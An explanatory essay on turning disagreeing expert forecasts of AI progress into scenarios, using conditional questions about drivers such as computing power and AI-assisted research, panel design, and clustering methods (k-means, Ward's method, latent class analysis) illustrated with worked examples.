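# Building scenarios of AI progress from grouped expert forecasts when experts disagree about what drives it

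## Why one median forecast can mislead

In expert elicitation, researchers question experts in a structured way so that they can compare the answers. They use it when data are scarce and nobody has a tested theory, as with the future of artificial intelligence. Surveys of AI experts go back half a century. In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) asked specialists when a list of imagined AI products would exist as prototypes and when they would reach the market.

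Many surveys now ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, and they tend to report the result as a single year. That year is usually the median, the middle answer when all the answers are ordered from earliest to latest. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050, and a 75% chance by 2065.

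Those last two dates show how uncertain a typical expert is about their own forecast. They don't measure the distance between the early camp and the late camp, which can be very large. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2025 survey that asked experts how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. One quarter of the experts put the likelihood at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%.

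### A date that nobody holds

Suppose five experts forecast that AGI will arrive in 2030 and five forecast 2060. The median of an even number of forecasts is, by convention, the midpoint between the middle two, so here it is 2045, a year none of the experts chose. The mean has the same problem, since it is also 2045.

The median also depends heavily on who is asked. Adding an eleventh expert could move it fifteen years, down to 2030 if that expert says 2030 or up to 2060 if they say 2060, even if none of the original ten change their minds. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks named forecasters individually, partly because a change in who is forecasting can be enough to shift an aggregate forecast.

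The median still has some merit. Dalkey (1967) pointed out in *Delphi* that it must be at least as close to the truth as the answers of half the respondents. In the example, the median of 2045 is off by fifteen years whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2060, while the late camp is off by thirty years in the first case and the early camp is off by thirty in the second. For someone who has to give a single year and would be badly harmed by a large error, 2045 is a reasonable choice.

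A median forecast of 2045 doesn't tell a planner what the world of 2045 will be like, because nobody on the panel has described it. The five experts who say 2030 presumably have some account of how AI gets there so fast, and the five who say 2060 have an account of what holds it up. A planner needs a scenario, which is a description of one possible future in which each driver has a stated condition and the conditions can hold together. A driver is a cause that speeds up or slows down AI progress, such as computing power or new training methods, and its condition might be that it keeps growing or that it stalls. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies strategy for AI governance, defines scenarios in much the same way, as combinations of parameters set to particular values. The two dates can be averaged, but neither camp would recognise an average of "computing power keeps growing" and "computing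 power stalls".

Experts can give different dates without disagreeing about the future. As a review by Sarma and colleagues points out, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both turn out right, because one is dating a capability and the other its economic consequences. Wording alone can shift a median by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Anyone who finds two camps in a set of forecasts should therefore first check that both were answering the same question. But definitions don't explain every disagreement. According to the same review, people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

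### One date, two reasons

In the 2030/2060 case, a simple chart of the answers would reveal the problem by showing two clusters with a gap between them. Disagreement is harder to detect when experts give the same date for different reasons. For example, two experts might both say 2035. Expert A thinks that existing methods will get there with enough computing power, and that computing power will probably keep growing. Expert B thinks that existing methods will run out and a new one will replace them. B also suspects that plentiful computing power keeps laboratories from looking very hard for the new method.

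Conditional questions reveal the difference between the two experts. An unconditional forecast, such as "a 50% chance of AGI by 2035", takes everything into account without assuming anything about the drivers. A conditional forecast assumes that a stated condition holds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both experts think computing power is equally likely to grow or stagnate.

| | AGI by 2035, unconditional | If computing power keeps growing | If computing power stalls |
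|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Expert B | 50% | 40% | 60% |

Each expert's unconditional forecast is the average of their two conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely they think each condition is. For A that gives 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%, and for B it gives 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 60% = 50%. A survey that collects only unconditional forecasts will show A and B in perfect agreement.

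Suppose news then arrives that growth in computing power has stalled. A's probability for 2035 falls from 50% to 20%, while B's rises from 50% to 60%. The midpoint between them falls only from 50% to 40%, which hides both the size of A's drop and the fact that B became more confident.

Experts can also give different forecasts while agreeing about what drives progress. Suppose expert C shares A's two conditional forecasts but thinks it 90% likely that computing power keeps growing. C's unconditional forecast is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%. This differs from A's unconditional forecast, while B's matches it, even though A and C hold the same view of what drives progress and would give the same forecast once they knew whether computing power had kept growing.

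There is some evidence that people can give similar forecasts while holding different theories about what drives the outcome. Tapio (2003), in *Disaggregative policy Delphi*, surveyed interest groups in Finnish transport about the economy, road traffic and carbon emissions, then interviewed them and found this among some respondents. His abstract says only that it happened occasionally, but Finnish transport is better understood than AI and has decades of data behind it. AI experts have much less shared data to test their theories against, so it probably happens at least as often among them.

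For AI, Sarma and colleagues say that an A and a B should respond differently to news about whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more improve on tasks that are new to them, or only on familiar tests. They also want forecasters to ask more conditional questions, because knowing that an event has a 20% chance tells an official little about whether a given policy would change that chance. A few researchers have begun to do this. For *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to question 8 AI experts and 10 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The participants forecast how much AI progress would accelerate, and how that would affect society, given several hypothetical results. With 18 participants the study is only a pilot, but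 conditional questions are the right kind for telling A from B.

### From consensus to camps

The best-known form of expert elicitation is the Delphi study, an anonymous survey in rounds, in which experts see the group's answers and reasons and may revise their own. Researchers at RAND developed it in the 1950s and 1960s as a way to reach agreement. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, gave its purpose as obtaining "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group. Anonymity was meant to avoid a problem Dalkey saw in committees, where the member who talks most tends to sway the group, whether or not that member knows most.

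*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) shows how the pull towards agreement worked in an early large study. The study had 82 respondents across six panels, each of which answered four questionnaires about two months apart. The panel on scientific breakthroughs considered 49 possible inventions. For each one, the researchers worked out the year by which each expert thought it had an even chance of existing, then took the median and the quartiles (the dates that mark off the earliest and latest quarters of the answers). Reliable weather forecasts had a median of 1975 and quartiles of 1972 and 1988. Gordon and Helmer judged that close enough to count as a consensus, told the panel so, and asked only those who strongly disagreed to give reasons.

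For other inventions, the answers converged over the rounds. The quartiles for chemical control over heredity moved from 1982 and 2033 to 1989 and 2015, narrowing the gap between them from 51 years to 26. The two researchers had made the wording of their questions more precise along the way, but they could only conjecture that this contributed to the convergence.

Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reported pronounced convergence of this kind in most of RAND's exercises. But there is less evidence than one might expect that experts converge because they learn from each other. In one experiment he describes, 23 people answered twenty factual questions, then revised their answers after seeing the group's. Another 11 answered the same questions twice without feedback. The two groups converged by comparable amounts on nearly all the questions, and the group without feedback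 was just as accurate. Most of the movement seems to have come from people thinking again. For questions about the far future, where nobody could check the answers, Dalkey claimed only that opinions converge.

The founders of Delphi had some interest in disagreement. Dalkey did not particularly try for unanimity and expected a spread of opinion to remain after the last round. He thought Delphi was one of the most efficient ways to uncover the "implicit models" behind people's opinions. Gordon and Helmer defined forecasting as mapping out possible futures rather than predicting a single one. But for each item they reported a median and a range, which don't show which expert believed what, or why.

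A later branch of the Delphi method kept the camps apart. Tapio called his version "disaggregative", in contrast to the traditional consensual kind. He sorted respondents into groups by cluster analysis and built a scenario from each group's numbers and arguments. Finnish researchers used this approach more than once. *The unholy marriage* reviews seven such studies from 1999 to 2008 and reports that combining the numbers with the reasons was difficult. Only one study combined them fully, and in the others one kind of material dominated. More recently, Kiviluoto, Tapio and colleagues (2022) questioned 30 experts on walking and cycling and built scenarios by combining cluster analysis with a reading of the experts' reasons. General advice on Delphi studies has also moved some way in this direction. Schmalz et al. (2020) note that the statements that divide a panel may be valuable results.

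AI seems well suited to this branch because consensus on it has been so hard to reach. Convergence Analysis describes a forecasting tournament in which specialists and superforecasters debated existential risks for months, with incentives to persuade each other. The two groups did not converge on the questions about AI.

Most published AI scenarios were instead invented by their authors. The economist Anton Korinek set out three futures: business as usual, AGI in about twenty years, and AGI in about five. The AI company Anthropic distinguished optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases according to how hard it is to make AI safe. *AI 2027*, by a group of forecasters, narrates one path to AGI in great detail, and according to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the same group has since published another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. A scenario by one author or team can follow a chain of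 causes much further than a questionnaire can. But it can't show how many other experts would accept that chain, or which futures the authors left out because they found them uninteresting. Tapio worried that researchers who write scenarios from their own views, even when they have survey material, will oversimplify and miss what the material contains.

Building scenarios from grouped forecasts is meant to tie the scenarios to expert opinions that other people can inspect. The researcher first defines exactly what the experts will forecast and chooses experts who differ. She asks them for dates, the condition they expect each driver to be in, and their rationales, which are the written reasons for their forecasts. In a Delphi study, she then shows them the group's answers and lets them revise their own. She uses cluster analysis to sort the experts into clusters, so that answers within a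 cluster are more similar to each other than to the rest. She uses content analysis to sort passages from the rationales into defined categories by written rules, then counts and compares the reasons within each cluster. Next, she lists the uncertain features of the future and the conditions each might take, removes the inconsistent combinations, and uses what remains to write a scenario for each cluster. As events occur, she checks the scenarios against them.

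All of this work depends on forecasts that may be poor. Convergence Analysis notes that the four AI scenarios Kilian and colleagues derived from an expert survey may describe the clusters of opinion accurately, but predict the future only as well as the experts do. Katja Grace and colleagues, who ran one of the largest surveys of AI researchers, warned that their respondents were not accurate forecasters across the range of questions. When answers lie very far apart, few of them can be near the truth, and grouping them does not make them more accurate.

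Clusters of forecasts may show things that the individual forecasts do not, such as which reasons go together or what news would prove a given group wrong. This seems more likely for some disagreements than for others. If the experts agree on what drives progress and differ only about its speed, a cluster may be little more than a label for "early" or "late". If they disagree about the drivers, the clusters could be far more informative, or they could put two experts with different views of the drivers in the same group because both forecast 2035.

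## Choosing experts and asking about drivers as well as dates

A researcher who asks only for dates can't distinguish between two experts who both forecast 2035 but disagree about what will drive progress. She also has to ask about the drivers, so before the first round she must decide which ones to include.

She can start with what experts already argue about. Sarma and colleagues trace disagreement about AGI to three questions: whether current methods are enough to reach it, how fast capabilities will rise once AI systems match people at key tasks, and how fast AI will spread through the economy. People who expect AGI by the early 2030s tend to think that current methods are enough and that AI will speed up its own development. Economic sceptics may accept all of that and still expect the economy to change slowly, because firms, regulators and factories take time to adapt.

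These points need some revision before they can serve as drivers. Whether current methods suffice depends on two causes, computing power and new methods, and a future could have plenty of one and little of the other. How fast capabilities rise is closer to an outcome than a cause, since it is much of what the experts are forecasting. The questionnaire should instead ask about the disputed cause, which is how much AI will speed up AI research. Adoption affects jobs and growth directly but capabilities only indirectly, for instance through the revenue that pays for computing power. That leaves four drivers: computing power, new methods, AI doing AI research, and speed of adoption.

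The RAND review summarises these arguments usefully, but language models drafted its text, and the human team corrected citations to papers that did not exist. At least one error seems to remain. In the review, Sarma and colleagues write that the 2023 survey's question about the full automation of labour involved economic deployment as well as capability, but Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. A researcher who relied on the review would mistake a difference in wording for a forecast of slow adoption.

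She should therefore read the works it cites. On methods, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the performance of language models improves predictably with computing power and data, while Yann LeCun argued in 2022 that such models lack an internal model of the world. On AI research, Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that AI would speed up its own development slightly, then modestly, then dramatically. In Tom Davidson's 2023 model, even partial automation could produce a large acceleration. On adoption, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in 2025 that earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to transform the economy. These works present the arguments well, but most of their evidence is now old.

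### What experts disagree about in late 2026

Even the people who build AI systems disagree about how much computing power matters. Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. He still thinks computing power may be the most important resource for AI research. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

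Part of Kaplan's evidence concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Three successive Claude models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet) had almost the same prediction error after pretraining, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. The difference in scores came from later training, especially reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing tasks well.

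OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, puts more weight on the first stage, arguing in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that pretraining creates a model's underlying intelligence and that later techniques mostly draw it out. His data give some support to both views. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining results barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of the progress in those years must have come from elsewhere. Pretraining results have improved sharply since GPT-5.2. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration to April 2024, roughly when laboratories turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason step by step.

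This history makes "a new method replaces current ones" difficult to define. Someone who said in 2023 that scaling would run out could call reasoning models the new method, while someone who said scaling would suffice could call them a refinement of the old one. Unless the questionnaire specifies whether such models count as a new method, the two could tick different boxes while expecting the same future. "Computing power keeps growing" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the largest single training run or to all the computing power a laboratory uses, including for experiments.

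The effect of AI on AI research is at least as contested. METR spent several months investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

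Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that progress sped up but disputes the cause. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

If AI doubles effective labour and computing power stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. If the laboratory also doubles the computing power it gives researchers, progress speeds up by a factor of 2. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic had a strong incentive to do both, because faster researchers can make use of more experiments. Once he counts the extra computing power, AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's estimate of 80% to less than 50%.

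At Google DeepMind, the disagreement is within one company. In October 2026 the laboratory reported, based partly on a survey of 12 senior staff, that AI had not significantly sped up its research overall. According to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human work. The same week, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that Gemini models were already helping to create their successors. Vihan Jain, who leads DeepMind's work on self-improving AI and AI for science, wrote on X that the laboratory's newest model was part of its own evolution.

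DeepMind's numbers are closer to METR's than DeepMind's conclusion suggests. Its internal index rose by 0.118 points a month after April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That is about 30% faster, which is at the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. The difference was not statistically significant, and the two companies measure progress differently. An expert could reasonably read these figures as a modest acceleration or as none.

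The laboratories also publish figures on how much of the work AI does. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the estimated success rate of AI agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rises from 23% in March to 46% in October. These figures would be convenient conditions to use in a questionnaire because anyone can check them later. But they measure automation rather than speed, and Sarma and colleagues warn that laboratories may need more automation just to keep up their current pace. A researcher who uses such a figure should ask separately how much the expert thinks that level of automation would speed up progress.

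### Three ways to ask about drivers

Suppose the researcher has chosen four dimensions, one for each driver. A dimension is an uncertain feature of the future, and its conditions are the values it may take. She could ask the experts to rate each condition on its own, make conditional forecasts, or choose a combination made up of one condition from each dimension.

Rating conditions alone is the simplest. The expert says, for example, that there is a 55% chance that computing power keeps growing and a 55% chance that a new method arrives. The trouble starts when the analyst tries to put those answers together. Expert B from the previous section thinks that plentiful computing power keeps laboratories from looking for a new method. With invented numbers, B's full view might be:

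| | New method arrives | No new method |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power keeps growing | 15% | 40% |
| Computing power stalls | 40% | 5% |

The first row and the first column each add up to 55%. An analyst who saw only those totals might write a scenario in which computing power grows and a new method arrives, since B rates each as more likely than not. But B gives that scenario only a 15% chance. Treating the two answers as independent would put it at about 30% (0.55 × 0.55), twice B's actual figure.

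If an expert gives one condition probability p and another probability q, the chance of both is between p + q − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of p and q. For B, the range is 10% to 55%. Ratings of single conditions can't narrow that range, however many experts give them.

Conditional forecasts show how much an expert thinks a driver matters. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used a version of them in a Delphi study of 272 experts. The panel judged 24 risks over five years, first assuming that organisations and governments carried on as before, then assuming that they took pragmatic steps to reduce the risks. In the first case, the panel gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. In the second, it gave five of them more than 10%. The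 comparison shows how much the experts expect the measures to help together, but not which measures they expect to help most.

Conditional forecasts also let the researcher check whether each expert's forecasts are consistent. An expert who gives AGI by 2035 a 60% chance if computing power grows and a 40% chance if it stalls can't consistently give it 70% overall, because the overall forecast has to lie between 40% and 60%. If an expert's forecasts are inconsistent, the researcher can ask the expert to reconsider them before the analysis begins.

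Experts can treat the condition in a forecasting question as evidence or as a cause. Asked "If you learned in 2030 that research computing power had grown tenfold, when would you expect AGI?", an expert may reason backwards to why it grew. Perhaps laboratories bought the computers because AI had already made their researchers more productive, as Tadepalli thinks Anthropic did. "If governments capped research computing power, when would you expect AGI?" is closer to a question about causes. The two kinds of question can have quite different answers, and if the wording is only "if computing power grows", each expert has to choose which kind to answer.

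Two drivers may also have a combined effect that neither has alone. For example, more computing power might speed up progress a great deal if AI can run its own experiments, and much less if it can't. To detect such effects, the researcher has to ask about pairs of dimensions. Since n dimensions form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, four dimensions give 6 pairs, and the fourteen in a long questionnaire of the kind Kilian and colleagues used give 91.

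Each pair of dimensions may need more than one forecast. If every dimension has three conditions, a pair has nine combinations, so four dimensions need 54 forecasts and fourteen need 819. At half a minute each, 819 forecasts would take an expert almost seven hours.

Choosing a whole combination takes far less time. The expert picks one condition for each dimension to describe the future she finds most likely. B would pick either growing computing power with no new method or stalled computing power with a new one, and so would avoid the analyst's mistake. But the choice doesn't show how probable she thinks that future is, so an expert who is almost certain of her combination gives the same answer as one who thinks it barely more likely than twenty others. Four dimensions of three conditions each make 81 combinations, so even the most likely one may be improbable.

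| Form of question | Answers needed, 4 dimensions | Answers needed, 14 dimensions | What the analyst can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate each condition alone | 12 | 42 | How likely each condition is, but not which occur together |
| Forecast conditionally, one driver at a time | 12 | 42 | How much each driver changes the forecast |
| Forecast conditionally, two drivers at a time | 54 | 819 | Whether the effect of one driver depends on another |
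| Choose a whole combination | 4 | 14 | Which conditions the expert expects together, but not how strongly |

I would rather see a study cover four drivers well, because a researcher can then use all three forms. She could ask every expert for an overall forecast, a rating of each condition, a forecast under each condition and a favourite combination, and ask about only the two or three pairs she most suspects. That comes to fewer than 60 answers, plus the rationales. With fourteen dimensions, she would have to drop most of the conditional questions, which are her best means of distinguishing expert A from expert B.

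### How wording changes the answers

Forecasts can depend heavily on how a question is worded. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, published in 2025, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for machines doing every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The second date is 69 years later, even though occupations consist of tasks, so machines that outperform humans at every task should be able to do every occupation too. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing makes a difference of ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

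The dates are now mostly of historical interest. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the first median moved 13 years earlier and the second 48 years earlier, and both surveys came before reasoning models. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still described the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel from April and May 2026 is newer, but its median of 2050 is for a different question, so comparing it with the 2023 survey's 2047 doesn't show that experts became slightly more cautious.

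In a large survey, it makes sense to give different wordings to randomly chosen groups and measure how much their answers differ. This is risky in a small study that will cluster experts by their answers, because one of the clusters might just be the people who got a particular wording. It is safer to test alternative wordings on other people beforehand and then give the whole panel the same one.

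Rationales can reveal problems that the test missed. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to rate the risk of harm to AI systems, using a severity scale that had no category for it. Several experts explained that their ratings reflected uncertainty about how to apply the scale rather than a view of the risk, and the researchers left that risk out of their main comparison.

### Whom to invite, and how many

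Grouping forecasts can reveal a camp only if the panel includes enough of its members. Suppose a tenth of all experts think that progress depends mainly on a new method. A random sample of 30 experts has a 41% chance of including fewer than three of them, and two people are hardly enough to form a cluster. For a random sample of 100, the chance is about 0.2%. A researcher with a small panel should therefore recruit people from each side of each dispute instead of sampling at random. Published work often shows which side an expert is on, and a short screening question can place the rest.

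If she invites five people from each camp, she can't use the sizes of the camps to estimate how common each view is among experts in general, because she chose those sizes herself.

The four drivers call for different kinds of expertise. Engineers and chip specialists may know most about computing power, AI researchers about methods, and economists and historians of technology about adoption. Karger and colleagues, for example, surveyed both economists and AI experts. People at the leading laboratories have the best information on AI doing AI research, as METR's redacted assessment shows. They may also have an interest in the answer, since their employers benefit if investors expect fast progress. It makes sense to invite them, record who employs them, and check later whether a cluster is mostly colleagues.

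The number of experts needed depends on how many clusters the researcher wants. Thirty experts in four clusters means seven or eight in each, few enough that one person changing their mind can noticeably alter a cluster's average. Some experts will also drop out. If a fifth of those remaining leave after each of the first two rounds, only 64% will finish the third, so she needs to start with 47 to end with 30.

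Saeri and colleagues' three-round study in late 2025 shows that much larger panels are possible. The researchers kept individual answers anonymous but listed many of the participants as co-authors, which probably made it easier to recruit busy people. But nobody in a panel this large is going to read the reasons of 271 other experts on 24 risks. The researchers used language models to help present and summarise the written feedback. In a study of camps, someone should check that such summaries include the minority's reasons, because omitting them would push the panel towards agreement.

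### Why simulated experts can't replace a panel

Recruiting all these people is slow, while a language model can answer a questionnaire in seconds as any expert the researcher describes. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) tested this approach on economic forecasts for the euro area. They selected 2,368 descriptions of economic experts, had GPT-4o answer as each one, and compared the results with 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters.

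The simulated panel was about as accurate as the human one, but its forecasts varied much less. For current-year inflation, the standard deviation was typically 0.030 percentage points among the simulated experts and 0.164 among the humans. In a typical round, at least half of the simulated experts gave exactly the same figure. Removing the descriptions made no measurable difference to GPT-4o's accuracy.

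Some of this agreement may come from the design. Iadisernia and Camassa kept only descriptions that passed their filter for neutrality, which would have removed people with strong opinions, and they gave every simulated expert the same economic data. GPT-4o is also an old model, and forecasting next year's inflation is much easier than forecasting AGI. A newer model with more opinionated descriptions might well produce a wider spread of forecasts.

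Forecasts from a language model playing experts still wouldn't be evidence of what experts think. Iadisernia and Camassa cite earlier work in which a language model given political leanings produced partisan inflation forecasts. A researcher could do the same for AI by describing one expert as a believer in scaling and another as a sceptic. Cluster analysis would then find the two camps she had written into the descriptions, and it couldn't reveal a view she had never heard of.

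## Grouping experts by cluster analysis

After collecting the answers, the researcher has to group the experts without knowing in advance how many groups there are. A computer does the sorting in well under a second. The result depends mostly on which answers the researcher chooses to compare and how she measures the difference between two experts.

### From answers to distances

She starts with a table that has one row per expert and one column per answer. The six experts below are invented and are not the experts A, B and C from earlier examples. Each rated two statements from 0 to 10, "scaling up current methods suffices for AGI" and "AGI needs a new method", and then gave the year by which they think AGI is 50% likely to exist.

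| Expert | Scaling suffices | New method needed | AGI date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 2032 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 2034 |
| C | 8 | 3 | 2048 |
| D | 2 | 9 | 2033 |
| E | 1 | 8 | 2050 |
| F | 3 | 9 | 2052 |

The usual measure of difference is Euclidean distance. She takes the difference between two experts in each column, squares it, adds up the squares and takes the square root. On the two ratings alone, A and C are √(1² + 1²) = 1.4 apart, while A and D are √(7² + 7²) = 9.9 apart.

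Adding the date column reverses this. A and C are now √(1² + 1² + 16²) = 16.1 apart, while A and D are still 9.9 apart. A looks more like D, even though they disagree about everything except the date, because the dates cover twenty years and the ratings cover only eight points.

To prevent this, researchers usually standardise each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that all columns have the same spread. A is then 1.9 from C and 3.0 from D. But standardising also gives every column equal weight, so a dispute covered by two columns counts twice as much as one covered by a single column. If ten questions are about computing power and two are about adoption, the clusters will mostly reflect views on computing power. Averaging related questions into one score per driver avoids this.

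Forecast dates are hard to cluster because some experts answer "never". *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a survey of the Swedish public, let respondents say that a development would not happen at all, an answer that has no place on a scale of years. A date as late as 2150 is almost as hard to handle, because squaring the differences between forecasts gives large differences extra weight and may put that one expert in a separate cluster. Each expert's probability of AGI by a fixed year is safer to use because it must lie between 0% and 100%.

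Conditional forecasts can also be used as columns. The two experts in the first section both gave AGI by 2035 a 50% chance, but one's forecast was 60 percentage points higher if computing power grew than if it stalled, while the other's was 20 points lower. A column for this difference would contain +60 for the first expert and −20 for the second, so they would no longer look identical.

### What k-means does

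The best-known clustering algorithm, k-means, looks for the k clusters that minimise

W = Σⱼ Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − mⱼ‖²,

where the inner sum covers the experts i in cluster j, xᵢ is an expert's row of answers, and mⱼ is the average row of that expert's cluster. W is small when everyone is close to their own cluster's average. If T is the same sum with all the experts in a single cluster, then 1 − W/T is the share of the variation that the clusters account for.

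The algorithm starts with k provisional centres, often k experts picked at random. It assigns every expert to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the experts assigned to it, and repeats both steps until no expert changes cluster.

This example clusters the experts on the two ratings, with k = 2 and A and D as the starting centres. B and C are nearer to A, and E and F are nearer to D. After the centres move to (8.3, 2.0) and (2.0, 8.7), no expert changes cluster, so the algorithm stops. T is 132.2 and W is 5.3, so the split into {A, B, C} and {D, E, F} accounts for about 96% of the variation in the ratings.

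Starting from A and B gives a very poor grouping. C, D and F are slightly nearer to A, and E is slightly nearer to B. The centres move to (5.5, 5.75) and (4.5, 4.5), and again nobody changes cluster. The algorithm stops with B and E in one cluster and everyone else in the other, a grouping that accounts for less than 3% of the variation. Because k-means makes only local improvements, it can stop at a poor grouping like this one, so a researcher should run it from about a hundred random starts and keep the result with the lowest W.

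### The same six experts, grouped two ways

If she runs k-means on the dates instead of the ratings, it puts A, B and D in an early cluster and C, E and F in a late one.

| Clusters | Share of variation in the ratings | Share of variation in the dates |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D, E, F | 96% | 17% |
| A, B, D and C, E, F | 14% | 98% |

Each split fits the columns that produced it very well and the rest poorly. Using all three columns doesn't settle which split is better, because the result depends on how the columns are weighted. With the raw numbers, the date split accounts for 79% of the variation and the driver split for 35%. After standardising, the driver split accounts for 69% and the date split for 42%. If she standardises and then lets the two ratings share the weight of one column, since they measure much the same dispute, each split accounts for about 56%.

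The scenarios depend on whether she clusters the experts by date or by driver. The date clusters would give her one scenario with AGI around 2033 and another with AGI around 2050. The early cluster's average rating for "scaling suffices" is 6.3, but A gave 9, B gave 8 and D gave 2, so the average describes none of them. The driver clusters would give her one scenario in which scaling suffices and another in which a new method arrives. Their average dates are 2038 and 2045, and every expert's date is at least four years from their own cluster's average. In both cases, averaging the columns she left out of the clustering causes the same problem as the single median.

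This disagreement matters when new evidence arrives. If no new method is in sight by 2031, D should probably abandon the 2033 forecast, while A and B have no reason to change theirs. Someone using the "AGI around 2033" scenario can't tell whether this evidence counts against it, because the experts who support it disagree about what it depends on.

She should therefore choose the columns before looking at the results, based on what the scenarios are for. An organisation that only needs to decide how soon to be ready can cluster on dates. The drivers matter more to a government considering whether to limit computing power. If she is unsure, it makes sense to cluster on the drivers and then show the dates within each cluster, even if they vary widely. This would show that C believes in scaling but expects it to take sixteen years longer than A does, which is worth a follow-up question.

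### Hierarchical clustering and latent classes

With k-means, the analyst has to choose the number of clusters in advance. With hierarchical clustering, she can choose it later. In its usual form, each expert starts as a separate cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one remains.

Once clusters have several members, we need a rule for deciding which two are closest. *Multivariate analyses in microbial ecology* lists the common measures: the distance between the two nearest members, the distance between the two furthest members, or the average distance over all pairs. Using the nearest members tends to form chains, in which two experts with little in common end up in the same cluster because of the experts between them. Ward's method, which *Molecular Reclassification of Crohn’s Disease* also describes, merges the two clusters whose merger adds least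 to the variation within clusters. Like k-means, it is designed to keep that variation low, but it works one merge at a time.

Ward's method, applied to all three standardised columns of the example, first merges A with B, which adds 0.1 to W, and then E with F, which adds 0.3. Adding C to A and B raises W by 2.2, and adding D to E and F raises it by 2.9. Merging the two remaining camps raises it by 12.5. The large jump from 2.9 to 12.5 suggests two clusters, divided by driver. The smaller jump from 0.3 to 2.2 suggests four, with each camp split into an early and a late part. A tree diagram called a dendrogram shows both levels.

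Ward's method never undoes a merge, so an early mistake stays. Running k-means starting from the averages of Ward's clusters can repair some of these mistakes.

Latent class analysis works differently. As *In simulated data and health records, latent class analysis was the optimum* explains, it fits a probability model to the answers instead of measuring distances. The model assumes that each expert belongs to one of several hidden classes, that each class has its own probability of giving each answer, and that within a class the answers are independent. The probability of a particular set of answers is then

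P(answers) = Σ_c π_c × Π_q P(answer to question q, given class c),

where π_c is the share of experts in class c. (With numerical ratings the method is usually called latent profile analysis.)

Latent class analysis has the advantage of giving each expert a probability of belonging to each class. Suppose there are two equally large classes. In the scaling class, 90% agree that scaling suffices and 20% agree that a new method is needed. In the other class, the percentages are reversed. For an expert who agrees only that scaling suffices, the weight is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36 for the scaling class and 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01 for the other, so the probability of belonging to the scaling class is 0.36/0.37, or 97%. For an expert who agrees with both statements, the weights are equal and the probability is 50%. K-means would assign this expert to one cluster without showing that the assignment was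 uncertain. The Millennium Project describes a newer network method with a similar aim, which lets items in a Delphi study belong to several clusters to different degrees.

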